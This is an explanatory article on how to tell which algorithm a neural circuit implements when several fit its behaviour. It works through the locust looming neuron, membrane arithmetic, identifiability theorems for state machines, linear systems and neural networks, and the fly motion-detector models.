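# How to tell which algorithm a neural circuit implements when several fit its behaviour

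## What it means for a neural circuit to compute something

A neural circuit is a group of nerve cells, or neurons, connected so that some influence others. Neuroscientists often say that such circuits, and sometimes single neurons, compute, meaning that they turn signals that stand for some quantities into a signal that stands for another. The lobula giant movement detector (LGMD), a neuron in the locust, responds to objects on a collision course with the animal. *Logarithmic Compression of Sensory Signals within the Dendritic Tree of a Collision-Sensitive Neuron* (Jones and Gabbiani, 2012) describes its output as resembling a product of two signals. One grows with the speed at which the object's image expands on the eye, and the other shrinks as the image gets larger. Yet on the paper's account the two signals merely add where they meet in the cell's membrane, so whether the LGMD seems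 to multiply or add may depend on whether one describes the whole neuron or its membrane.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

Part of the puzzle goes away if we separate what a system works out, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. The vision researcher David Marr made this distinction famous in a 1982 book, using a supermarket cash register as his example.

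A cash register adds prices. The *function computed* is addition, a mapping from pairs of numbers to single numbers, so 3 and 4 go to 7 whatever numerals the machine uses. Marr explained why the register adds rather than multiplies by appealing to rules that shoppers think reasonable. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not change the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr took these rules to define addition. Strictly, other operations obey them too, such as taking the cube root of the sum of the cubes, but only addition also satisfies the rule that any number of identical tins costs that number times the price of one.

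The *algorithm* is the series of steps, and it depends on how the machine represents numbers. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals. Most cash registers work with ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. Other procedures would give the same totals, even using the same numerals.

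The *implementation* is the gears or transistors that perform the steps. A child with a pencil may follow the same carrying procedure as the cash register without any of its parts. Marr's most extreme example was a machine that two programmers built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set, to play tic-tac-toe using the standard unbeatable strategy.

Marr thought these levels were only loosely connected, and warned against inferring an algorithm directly from neural recordings. The division into three levels is not essential. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had listed four, with a separate level for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms before any hardware implements them.

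Whittington and Dorrell (2026) still use this scheme in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, where they define an algorithm as a set of steps that solve a problem by manipulating data in a particular format. They argue that surprisingly few biological details restrict which algorithms a brain can use, and tentatively suggest that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs, usually don't. They allow for exceptions, and the locust neuron may be one, because according to Jones and Gabbiani its dendrites carry out a step of the algorithm.

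### Multiplying by adding

That algorithm relies on logarithms. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get it, so log₂ 4 is 2 and log₂ 8 is 3. Add the two logarithms and the result is 5. Raise 2 to the 5th power and the result is 32, which is 4 × 8. For any positive x and y,

2^(log₂ x + log₂ y) = x × y

and other bases work just as well. Subtracting the logarithms divides instead: 2^(3 − 2) is 2, which is 8 ÷ 4. The trick works because multiplication of positive numbers obeys the same rules as the shoppers' addition, with 1 in the role of zero. Order and grouping make no difference, multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and dividing undoes a multiplication.

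Repeated addition (8, 16, 24, 32) is another way to multiply 4 by 8. Both procedures start from 4 and 8 and end at 32, but the first passes through 2, 3 and 5, while repeated addition passes through 16 and 24. Someone who sees only the inputs and the output cannot tell which procedure was used, but a 5 among the intermediate values is a strong clue that it was the first.

In the proposal for the locust neuron, the dendrites compress the speed signal logarithmically, the membrane adds a negative signal for size, and a roughly exponential conversion produces the cell's output. In Marr's terms, the function computed is a product, the algorithm is to take logarithms, add and exponentiate, and the dendrites and membrane are the implementation. The cell as a whole can therefore be said to multiply, even though one of its steps is addition. Experiments are needed to tell whether the neuron takes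 these steps or multiplies in some other way.

### How a neuron combines its inputs

Neurons mostly communicate at *synapses*, junctions where one cell releases a chemical that opens channels in the next cell's membrane. Ions flow through these channels and change the *membrane potential*, the voltage inside the cell relative to outside. In many resting neurons, it is near −70 millivolts (mV). The LGMD receives roughly 15,000 synapses that excite it and about 1,000 that inhibit it.

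*Excitation* moves the membrane potential towards the threshold for a *spike*, a brief electrical pulse that travels along the cell's output fibre. *Inhibition* moves it away from the threshold or weakens the effect of excitation. *Excitatory and Inhibitory Postsynaptic Potentials* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) describes synaptic input as changing the probability that the receiving cell will spike. A single excitatory input is seldom large enough to trigger a spike, according to *Postsynaptic Potentials* in Introduction to Neuroscience, so a neuron's output depends on how its inputs combine. The *firing rate* is the number of spikes per second, so a neuron that spikes every 10 milliseconds has a firing rate of 100.

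The *conductance* of a set of channels is how easily current passes through them, and it rises as more of them open. Their *reversal potential* is the membrane potential at which the current through them changes direction. Open channels always pull the membrane potential towards this value. In Jones and Gabbiani's model of the LGMD, the excitatory channels have a reversal potential of 0 mV and the inhibitory ones −75 mV, while a constant background leak pulls the membrane potential towards −70 mV.

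### The steady-state voltage equation

If the inputs hold still for long enough, the pulls balance and the voltage settles at

V = (g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + … + gₙEₙ) / (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

Here V is the membrane potential, each g is the conductance of one set of channels (the leak counts as one set), and each E is that set's reversal potential. The voltage is, as PhysiologyWeb describes it, a weighted average. Each reversal potential is weighted by its conductance, so the most open channels count for most.

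The formula follows from a longer equation that *Synaptic Input*, a teaching handout (Heeger, 2000), sets out term by term. The current through each set of channels is g × (V − E). Any net current charges the membrane and changes its voltage. When the voltage is steady, the currents sum to zero, and solving for V gives the fraction above.

The table shows how the equation behaves with example values. It uses the reversal potentials from Jones and Gabbiani's model, a leak conductance of 1, and values for the other conductances chosen for convenience.

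| Excitatory conductance | Inhibitory conductance | Voltage (mV) | Change from leak alone (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −70.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −35.0 | +35.0 |
| 2 | 0 | −23.3 | +46.7 |
| 0 | 1 | −72.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −48.3 | +21.7 |

Doubling the excitation produces much less than double the effect, because the voltage can approach 0 mV but never pass it. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (Borst, 2018) derives the general result that in a passive membrane, one without voltage-dependent channels, two excitatory inputs together always produce less than the sum of their separate effects. For tiny inputs, the shortfall nearly vanishes. A conductance of 0.01 raises the voltage by 0.69 mV and a conductance of 0.02 raises it by 1.37 mV, which is close enough to addition for most purposes.

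Inhibition alone lowers the voltage by only 2.5 mV, but it reduces the response to excitation by 13.3 mV. This is called *shunting inhibition*. The extra open channels increase the denominator of the fraction, which weakens the effect of every other input. Removing inhibition while adding excitation produces something closer to multiplication. If the inhibitory channels start open, with the voltage at −72.5 mV, adding excitation alone raises the voltage by 24.2 mV, and closing the inhibitory channels alone raises it by 2.5 mV. Doing both at once raises it by 37.5 mV, far more than the 26.7 mV sum of the separate effects. Borst proposed that motion-detecting neurons in the fly use this combination to amplify one signal by another.

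The arithmetic a membrane performs depends on how its inputs reach it, so "the membrane only adds" is a simplification. Heeger gets exact addition by pairing each excitatory input with an inhibitory one that falls by as much as the first rises, which keeps the denominator of the voltage equation constant. He gets division from an input whose channels have a reversal potential equal to the resting voltage. When voltage is measured from rest, this input increases the denominator and adds nothing to the numerator. He offers both as exercises with the equations and says they are not meant to be realistic physiology.

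The same equation can also approximate a logarithm, which turns equal ratios into equal steps. With the numbers above, doubling the excitatory conductance from 0.5 to 1 raises the voltage by 11.7 mV, and doubling it again to 2 adds another 11.7 mV. The next doubling adds only 9.3 mV, so the approximation holds over a limited range. In Jones and Gabbiani's simulations, which use a far more detailed model, the locust neuron's logarithmic step also occurs between the synaptic conductances and the voltage near the site where spikes begin.

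The equation treats the cell as a single point, although voltage can differ from branch to branch in a large neuron. It also ignores the time the membrane takes to charge. The fly model in *The computation of directional selectivity in the Drosophila OFF motion pathway* uses the equation on the assumption that this delay is negligible. Nor does the equation describe how voltage is converted into spikes. Heeger deliberately treats spikes only as a means of transmitting the membrane potential and sets aside any processing in the conversion. In the locust proposal, that conversion performs the exponentiation, so an account that stopped at voltage would miss the last step of the algorithm.

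### Two kinds of doubt

*Underdetermination* means that the data gathered so far fit several hypotheses. For example, a circuit that takes 4 and 8 and outputs 32 could be multiplying by repeated addition or by adding logarithms. More data, such as a measurement of the intermediate quantities, might show which method it uses.

*Computational indeterminacy* means that several computations fit even the full physical facts about a system. In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf describe a box that adds if its voltages stand for numbers and multiplies if they stand for logarithms of numbers, and nothing inside the box favours either interpretation.

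### Why the choice of algorithm matters

Telling apart two algorithms that give the same answers matters because they often agree only on the inputs that somebody has tried. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a small artificial network that must sort four points into two classes. The points sit at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite corners in the same class, and a small difference in height also separates the classes. The network can sort by height, using two internal units, or give each corner its own unit, using four. Both solutions classify all four points correctly, but if one point is moved to the other class's height, a network that uses only height will change its answer and one that uses the corners will not.

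Algorithms also tend to fail in different ways near their limits, and Marr used such failures as evidence. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two procedures for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first and probably uses something like the second. Different methods of multiplying also produce different errors. When numbers are multiplied by adding their base-2 logarithms, rounding each logarithm to the nearest tenth changes the product by up to about 7 per cent, whatever its size. When 4 × 8 is calculated by adding 8 four times, leaving out one addition makes the result 8 too low.

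Damage also distinguishes between algorithms that fit the same behaviour. If the logarithmic procedure loses its final step, the inputs 4 and 8 give 5. If it loses the logarithms but keeps the final step, they give 2 to the 12th, or 4,096. Repeated addition has neither step. Biological damage rarely removes exactly one step, but the same reasoning applies to cases such as the fly's motion-detecting T4 cells. *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron* (Groschner, Malis and colleagues, 2022) found that these cells respond to a broader range of directions when they lack one receptor.

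The choice also matters for what else a circuit could do. *Scaling Our World View*, a 2018 review, points out that multiplication is trivial for a network whose signals are logarithms, but that the network would need an extra exponential step to add the original quantities. Fresco and colleagues suggest that the locust neuron might add its inputs in some other visual task, perhaps in response to receding objects, if the inputs there were related differently to what the animal sees. They present this as a conceivable case, without recordings to support it.

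## What input–output behaviour can and cannot determine

Mathematicians have worked out what an experimenter could learn about a circuit by presenting every possible input, for as long as necessary, and measuring every output exactly. No real experiment comes close to this. For some kinds of circuit, infinitely many internal arrangements would fit even these perfect data. For others, the data would determine every connection, provided the experimenter already knew a good deal about the parts.

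### Machines with a finite number of states

The mathematician Edward Moore studied the problem in a 1956 paper, *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*. A sequential machine receives one input symbol at a time, moves between a finite number of internal states, and produces an output that depends on its current state. The experimenter can choose the inputs and observe the outputs but cannot look inside the machine.

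Two machines receive zeros and ones. The *counter* counts the ones up to three and returns to 0 at the fourth. The *logger* stores whether the number of ones so far is even or odd, and what the last input was. Both have four states, and both display 0 when the number of ones so far is even and 1 when it is odd.

| Latest input | Counter's state | Logger's state | Display of both |
|---|---|---|---|
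| (start) | 0 | even, last input 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | odd, last input 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | even, last input 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | even, last input 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | odd, last input 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | even, last input 1 | 0 |

No sequence of inputs will make the displays disagree, because in both machines a one always switches the display and a zero never does. Yet the machines' internal states don't correspond. After two more ones, the logger is back in the state it was in at the end of the table, while the counter has gone from 2 to 0. When the zero arrives, the logger's state changes but the counter's doesn't. So renaming the states of one machine cannot turn it into the other, and opening the cases would reveal that the machines store different information.

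Perfect data still show that any machine that behaves like these two must be in different states after an even and an odd number of ones, because otherwise its display would sometimes be wrong. A two-state machine that stores only this distinction would behave the same way. Moore proved that, for machines in which every state can be reached from every other, there is exactly one smallest machine with the same behaviour, apart from the names of its states. Input–output behaviour therefore shows which differences between past inputs a circuit has to preserve, but not how it stores them or what else it stores.

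Moore also showed that no finite experiment can fully determine how an unknown machine behaves, because some other machine would have given the same results and would behave differently on a later test. An upper limit on the number of states changes this. If a machine has n states that all differ in their effects, a test of n − 1 steps is enough to tell any two of them apart.

### Linear systems

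The quantities in neurons vary smoothly, so a closer analogy is a system whose internal variables are numbers. The simplest such systems are *linear*, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each. In the early 1960s, Rudolf Kalman worked out what can be inferred about a linear system's internal equations from its responses.

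In one example, two units receive the same input u. At every time step, one keeps 80 per cent of its value and the other keeps 40 per cent. The output y is the sum of their values.

p(next) = 0.8p + u
q(next) = 0.4q + u
y = p + q

This is the parallel wiring, since neither unit affects the other. In a loop wiring, two neighbouring units, s and d, excite each other, but only s receives the input and only s drives the output.

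s(next) = 0.6s + 0.2d + 2u
d(next) = 0.2s + 0.6d
y = s

Starting from zero, a single pulse of input (u = 1 for one step) has these effects:

| Step after pulse | p | q | s | d | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.512 | 0.064 | 0.576 | 0.448 | 0.576 |

The two circuits' outputs are identical because s is always p + q and d is always p − q. Any input is a series of larger and smaller pulses, so two linear systems that respond identically to one pulse respond identically to every input. But a neuroscientist would describe one circuit as a pair of independent memories that fade at different speeds and the other as a single memory sustained by feedback.

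Sums and differences are only one choice of internal variables. The internal equations can be written as x(next) = Ax + Bu and y = Cx, where x is the list of internal variables, u is the input, y is the output, and A, B and C are tables of weights. The response to a pulse is then CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. For any invertible change of coordinates T, the weights T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT give the same series, because each T cancels with a T⁻¹. Kalman's theory shows that systems with the same response and the smallest possible number of variables can differ only by such a change of coordinates. In the example, every two-variable version must have the decay rates 0.8 and 0.4, though neither number appears among the weights of the loop.

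Larger systems leave more undetermined, because the data constrain only what inputs can affect and what affects the output. They don't constrain a unit that receives input but never affects the output, or one that would affect the output but that no input ever moves from zero. The undetermined part can also be a combination of units. If q also kept 80 per cent of its value, p and q would always be equal, whatever the input, and a single unit with twice the output weight could replace both.

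Networks without feedback have the same problem. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a random walk through the weights of a two-layer linear network, in which the weights and the activity of the middle layer change continuously while the output stays the same. A neuroscientist would record the activity of that layer, which in such a network could differ between two animals, or drift within one, without any difference in the output.

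Disturbing the circuit's internal units distinguishes the two wirings. Holding q at zero changes the parallel wiring's response to a pulse to 1, 0.8, 0.64, while holding d at zero changes the loop's response to 2, 1.2, 0.72. Input–output data therefore underdetermine the choice between them, and settling it requires data from inside the circuit.

### When behaviour fixes the weights

It would be natural to expect nonlinear networks to be worse, since they are harder to analyse. In certain classes of network the opposite is true. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function computed by a network of a common type almost always fixes its weights, and Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, gives the theorem in a convenient form. For one input x and h units in the middle layer, the output is

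f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each unit has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a. Two changes obviously leave the function alone. One is to list the units in a different order. The other is to reverse all three signs of a unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the two reversals cancel. Sussmann's theorem is that there are no others, unless the network contains a redundant unit. With three units, that leaves 48 settings of the weights, all of them the same circuit under different labels and signs.

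A unit is redundant if its outgoing weight is zero, if its incoming weight is zero (so that it adds only a constant), or if its incoming weight and bias equal those of another unit, either exactly or with both signs reversed. Two units with identical incoming weights and biases and outgoing weights of 1 and 2 together contribute 3 tanh(x), as do two with outgoing weights of 100 and −97. Farrugia-Roberts shows that if a network has any redundant unit, one can move its weights continuously between any two settings that produce the same output, without changing the output along the way. If at least half the units are superfluous, seven straight-line moves are enough.

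In *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* (1993), Francesca Albertini and Eduardo Sontag extended uniqueness to networks with feedback, which are closer to neural circuits. They proved that, under weak conditions that exclude special cases, two continuous-time networks with the same input–output behaviour must have the same number of neurons and the same weights, except at most for sign reversals. The units' response curve need not be known beforehand, because the input–output measurements essentially determine it too.

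A companion paper, Albertini and Sontag's *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, shows why units with a curved response make a network easier to identify from its behaviour. The network starts from rest and receives one input value, u. If it has one input channel and one output channel, its response is a sum of terms c × tanh(bu), one for each unit. Curves such as tanh(u), tanh(2u) and tanh(3u) are *linearly independent*, meaning that no weighted sum of them is zero for every u unless all the weights are zero. So if two networks respond identically, each term in one must match a term in the other. Longer input sequences then determine the connections between units. Terms can't be matched this way if the units are linear, because a response of 3u could come from one unit or from two that contribute u and 2u.

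The same curve rules out the change of coordinates that linked the parallel wiring to the loop. That change works only if adding two signals and then applying the unit's response gives the same result as applying the response to each signal and then adding. For p = q = 1, tanh(p + q) is about 0.96, while tanh(p) + tanh(q) is about 1.52. Reordering and sign reversal are the only changes of coordinates that give the same result whether they are applied before or after the curve.

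Besides the curve, the theorem assumes that every unit is of the same known kind, applying the curve to a weighted sum. In the discrete-time version, every unit also receives some input directly and contributes directly to the output, and no two units have the same incoming weights up to sign. The inputs must be able to move the underlying linear system in every dimension. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag drop the requirement that the network start from rest, but they require that any two starting states be distinguishable from the output. They show that uniqueness fails without this condition in the class of networks they study. For example, a network with units that never influence the output behaves exactly like a smaller one without them.

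The choice of curve also matters more than one might expect. Many artificial networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give a short example of what can go wrong. Writing ρ for the ReLU,

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

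for every x. Try x = 3. On the left, the inner unit receives −2 and outputs 0, so the outer one outputs 1. On the right, the units output 3 and 2, and the difference is 1. The network on the left uses two units in series and the one on the right uses two in parallel, which makes them different algorithms for the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei supply a full set of rewriting rules that lead from any ReLU network to every other with the same behaviour, apart from degenerate cases and for inputs between 0 and 1. For tanh networks, the only rule needed is the sign reversal, together with reordering.

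In some cases, a ReLU network's function still determines its weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, consider networks with a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of units in each. They show that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is a whole region of weight settings that the function determines, up to reordering units within a layer and rescaling them (for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights). They also construct a region where the weights can vary in other ways without changing the function, even though no smaller version of the network could compute it. Removing every superfluous unit therefore doesn't always make the weights unique.

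Whether a network's input–output function determines its weights can depend on differences in the activation curve too small for any instrument to detect, which is a problem for anyone studying a brain. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, consider a ReLU capped at 1. With this curve, ρ(x) − ½ρ(2x) − ½ρ(2x − 1) is zero for every x, so three distinct units can cancel completely and the function doesn't determine the weights. But they also prove that there are curves arbitrarily close to this one for which the function determines the whole network, including the number of layers, as long as no two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases.

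The uniqueness theorems are of limited use to neuroscience because they apply to exact equality between two functions, whereas an experiment can only show that two functions are similar over the inputs tried. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *A geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, note that many networks can give rise to similar responses. The theorems also require the experimenter to know what the network's parts do. A researcher who is unsure whether a dendrite adds, divides or takes logarithms doesn't know which class of network to apply them to.

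### Sums, products and stretched scales

In *Multiplication and stimulus invariance in a looming-sensitive neuron*, Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues (2004) write the calculation proposed for the locust neuron as a × 1/b = exp(log(a) − log(b)). This raises a more specific version of the problem, which is whether recordings of the output alone could distinguish a neuron that multiplies from one that adds.

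Suppose two features of a stimulus contribute positive amounts A and B, and the response R is some increasing function G of their product. Suppose also that nobody knows the shape of G. Then

A circuit's response R to two positive inputs A and B may depend on their product, so that R = G(A × B). The same response can be written as a function of a sum, R = F(a + b), where a = log A, b = log B and F(z) = G(exp z). Conversely, any response R = F(a + b) can be written as R = G(A × B), where A = exp a, B = exp b and G(z) = F(log z). Input–output measurements therefore cannot determine whether the circuit multiplies or adds unless something else constrains how it transforms its inputs and output.

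The first line turns any multiplicative law into an additive one, and the second turns it back. Both F and G are increasing, so anyone who allows one must allow the other. In a neuron, the unknown function might be the output nonlinearity, which turns membrane potential into a firing rate. If its shape is unconstrained, "multiplies" and "adds, then exponentiates" describe the same input–output behaviour.

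The proof assumes that the contributions A and B can be rescaled along with the output. If the law has to use x and y exactly as the experimenter measured them, rescaling the output can't turn a sum into a product. The pair 1 and 6 has a larger sum than 3 and 3 (7 against 6) but a smaller product (6 against 9), and no increasing function can reverse an order. An experiment on the locust can therefore show how image speed trades off against image size, and so support a particular product as the function computed, but it can't show whether the cell represents speed as a plain number or as a logarithm while computing it.

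Psychologists have argued about the same fact for decades, because they often use test scores to measure things they cannot observe. Suppose one group recalls 10 words after a short study period and 20 after a long one, and another group recalls 20 and 40. The extra time adds 10 words in the first group and 20 in the second, but the benefits are equal on a logarithmic scale because both scores double. Geoffrey Loftus pointed out in 1978 that a change of scale could remove many of the interactions psychologists reported, and that such interactions are weak evidence about memory itself unless a theory specifies how memory relates to the score. If the second group's score had instead fallen from 40 to 20, no scale that preserves the order of the scores could have removed the interaction.

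In 2012, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed researchers, textbooks and published articles and found that, despite the warning, experimental psychologists were still generally unaware of the problem. Loftus had suggested one way around it in 1985, in a dispute with Norman Slamecka about whether people forget well-learned material more slowly. Slamecka and Brian McElree had compared how far scores fell over a given delay, whereas Loftus compared how long they took to fall from one given level to another. Stretching the scale changes the size of a drop but keeps equal scores equal, so it doesn't affect a comparison of times at matched scores. The neural equivalent is to look for different stimuli that produce the same firing rate.

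Input–output data can also rule out the additive and multiplicative laws together. Take three speeds that contribute a₁, a₂ and a₃, and three sizes that contribute b₁, b₂ and b₃. If speed 1 with size 2 gives a larger response than speed 2 with size 1, and speed 2 with size 3 gives a larger one than speed 3 with size 2, then

a₁ + b₂ > a₂ + b₁ and a₂ + b₃ > a₃ + b₂.

Adding the inequalities and cancelling shows that a₁ + b₃ must exceed a₃ + b₁. A neuron that responded more to speed 3 with size 1 than to speed 1 with size 3 would therefore obey neither law on any scale. Zero can distinguish the two laws, because a zero factor makes a product zero whatever the other factor is, and no finite term in a sum can do that. The two-line proof does not cover this case because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

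### Three models of motion detection

The best-known case of different algorithms producing the same outputs comes from vision. A single light-sensitive cell responds in the same way whichever direction an edge crosses it, so a circuit must compare neighbouring points to work out direction. In *How fly neurons compute the direction of visual motion*, Borst, Haag and Mauss (2019) say that any such circuit needs at least two inputs from different places, different timing for the two, and a nonlinear interaction between them. The interaction must be nonlinear because delaying a signal does not change its average, so a circuit that only added its inputs would have the same average output for both directions.

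Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed their *correlator* after watching how beetles turned as they walked on a spherical maze. Let A and B be the signals from a point on the left and a point on the right, and let A′ and B′ be delayed versions of them. One half of the detector multiplies A′ by B, the other multiplies A by B′, and the output is the difference:

R = A′B − AB′

A spot moving right reaches A first. If the delay matches the travel time, A′ arrives together with B and the first product is large. A spot moving left makes the second product large and the output negative. This output is called *opponent* because it subtracts one direction from the other.

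Borst and colleagues attribute the model's influence to predictions that were both quantitative and counterintuitive, and one of them takes only a few lines. When a striped pattern drifts right, let the signal at A be sin(ωt) and the signal at B be sin(ωt − φ), where ω depends on how many stripes pass per second and φ on the distance between the points relative to the stripes' width. Suppose the delay comes from a filter that multiplies the signal's size by g and shifts it by θ. Averaged over time, A′B is (g/2)cos(φ − θ) and AB′ is (g/2)cos(φ + θ), so

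average R = g sin φ sin θ

For a simple low-pass filter with time constant τ, g sin θ equals ωτ/(1 + ω²τ²), which is largest when ω = 1/τ. The detector is therefore tuned to temporal frequency, the number of pattern cycles passing per second, rather than to speed. With a time constant of 50 milliseconds, it responds best to about 3.2 cycles per second. That is 64 degrees per second if each cycle spans 20 degrees, and 128 if each spans 40. According to Borst and colleagues, large motion-sensitive neurons in the fly, called tangential cells, are tuned to temporal frequency as the model requires.

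Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed a different model for direction-selective cells in the rabbit's retina. In their *veto* model, a signal from one point passes unless a delayed signal from the other arrives at the same moment and blocks it. For a detector that prefers rightward motion, A provides the excitation and B′ the veto. A spot moving left reaches B first, so the veto arrives in time to block the signal from A. When the spot moves right, the signal from A gets through before the veto arrives. The veto therefore weakens the response to the non-preferred direction, rather than strengthening the response to the preferred one as the correlator's half-detector does.

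Even so, the two are close relatives. If signals are either 0 or 1, "A and not B′" is A(1 − B′), or A − AB′, which contains one of the correlator's products with its minus sign. Subtract the mirror-image detector and the result is

A(1 − B′) − B(1 − A′) = (A′B − AB′) + (A − B)

Over a long stretch of a uniform moving pattern, A and B have the same average, so the last bracket vanishes and the average output equals the correlator's. This match depends on the all-or-nothing arithmetic. Borst and colleagues treat the veto as a division, which would not give the same expression with graded signals.

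Edward Adelson and James Bergen published the *motion-energy* model in 1985, with human vision in mind. It never multiplies one point's signal by another's. It adds and subtracts them, squares the results, and sums the squares to obtain an "energy" for each direction:

rightward energy = (A′ + B)² + (A − B′)²
leftward energy = (A′ − B)² + (A + B′)²

The opponent output is the difference. For any two numbers, (m + n)² − (m − n)² = 4mn, because the squares cancel and only the cross terms remain. Applied to the pair A′ and B this gives 4A′B, and applied to A and B′ it gives −4AB′. So

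rightward energy − leftward energy = 4(A′B − AB′)

which is four times the correlator's output at every instant and for every stimulus. The identity is also another way to multiply 4 by 8, besides repeated addition and logarithms. Their sum is 12 and their difference is 4, the squares are 144 and 16, and a quarter of the gap between the squares is 32.

Gabbiani and colleagues call the correlator and the energy model "formally equivalent". Borst, in the 2018 paper on amplification in the fly, lists the correlator, the veto and the energy model among several "partially equivalent" models, and the weaker phrase is more accurate. The derivation requires both models to start from the same four signals. Adelson and Bergen's filters pool light over overlapping patches, so a correlator that compares two points matches the energy model only if its inputs are pooled over the same patches. The squaring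 must also be exact, and the two directions must have equal weight. No further nonlinearity can act on the energies before the subtraction, or the unwanted squared terms will not cancel.

The correlator and the energy model share almost no intermediate values. Suppose that A = 1, A′ = 3, B = 4 and B′ = 2. The correlator computes the products 12 and 2, and outputs their difference, 10. The energy model forms the sums and differences 7, −1, −1 and 3, squares them to get 49, 1, 1 and 9, and combines these into a rightward energy of 50 and a leftward energy of 10. Its output is 40, four times the correlator's, as the identity requires, but it never computes the products 12 and 2.

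A single flash of light at one point can distinguish the models if someone can record from a half-detector before the subtraction. The correlator's half gives no response, because one of its factors is zero. The energy model's rightward half responds to a flash at either point, because its output still includes the squares of the individual signals. The veto detector responds to a flash at A but not to one at B. After the subtraction, the correlator and the energy model both give zero, so the flash no longer distinguishes them.

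In the fly, the tangential cells come after the subtraction. Borst and colleagues compare them to the correlator's final stage, because motion in the preferred direction raises their membrane potential and motion in the opposite direction lowers it. For decades researchers could record from these cells but not from the T4 and T5 cells that supply them, which were too small for electrodes. The agreement between tangential cells and the correlator was therefore equally good evidence for an opponent energy model with the same filters, and researchers had to measure T4 and T5 to choose between the two models.

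## Fitting formulas to the locust looming neuron's firing rate

The output of the LGMD, the locust neuron that may multiply by adding logarithms, is much easier to record than that of the fly's T4 and T5 cells. Each LGMD spike triggers one spike in a second neuron, the descending contralateral movement detector (DCMD). The DCMD has an unusually thick output fibre, so an electrode against the nerve cord can pick up its spikes. Researchers can therefore measure the LGMD's firing rate without putting an electrode inside either cell. Since the 1990s, they have used such recordings to look for a formula that links the firing rate to what the locust sees, and have arrived at a formula that is a product.

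### The image of an approaching object

An object that heads straight for the eye at constant speed fills an angle of

θ = 2 arctan(l / (|v|τ))

where l is half the object's width, |v| is its speed and τ is the time left before collision. Width and speed matter only through the ratio l/|v|, which is itself a time. A square 12 cm across approaching at 2 metres per second and one 24 cm across approaching at 4 metres per second both have an l/|v| of 30 milliseconds (ms), and their images are the same size at every moment before collision.

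The image grows slowly at first and then very fast. Its angular speed, the rate at which θ increases, is

θ′ = 2(l/|v|) / (τ² + (l/|v|)²)

With l/|v| at 30 ms, the image grows at 21 degrees per second when collision is 400 ms away and at about 1,000 degrees per second when it is 50 ms away.

In *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron* (1999), Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent simulated such approaches with dark squares on a fast monitor, using values of l/|v| from 5 to 50 ms. The neuron's firing rate rose as the square approached, peaked and then fell, and the peak came earlier for large or slow objects. In each of 15 neurons, the time from the peak to collision was an almost exactly linear function of l/|v|, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.

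If that line has slope α and crosses the vertical axis at −δ, the firing rate peaks α × l/|v| − δ before collision. At a moment δ earlier, the time to collision was α × l/|v|. Putting this into the formula for θ gives 2 arctan(1/α), which doesn't depend on the object's size or speed. The peak therefore comes a fixed delay after the image reaches a fixed angular size. Across the animals, that threshold size ranged from about 15 to 40 degrees and the delay from 15 to 35 ms.

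Lowering the contrast reduced the number of spikes, and warming the animal by about ten degrees shortened each spike, but neither changed when the firing peaked. Rind and Simmons had argued that an earlier version of the result was an artefact of the monitor. Close to collision, the image on a slow monitor jumps by more than 3 degrees per frame, and such large jumps might fail to stimulate the locust's motion detectors, making the firing drop. Gabbiani and colleagues replied that in slow approaches the firing peaked while the jumps were still well below 3 degrees. Cutting the refresh rate from 200 to 67 images per second also had no consistent effect on the peak's timing.

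### A product that peaks at a fixed size

Nicholas Hatsopoulos, Fabrizio Gabbiani and Gilles Laurent had proposed a formula for the firing rate in 1995, in *Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron*. It multiplies the image's speed by a decreasing exponential function of its size. With the delay included, the firing rate at time t is proportional to

θ′(t − δ) × exp(−α θ(t − δ))

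with θ in radians. Speed acts as excitation and size as inhibition, which agrees with what physiologists knew about the LGMD's inputs.

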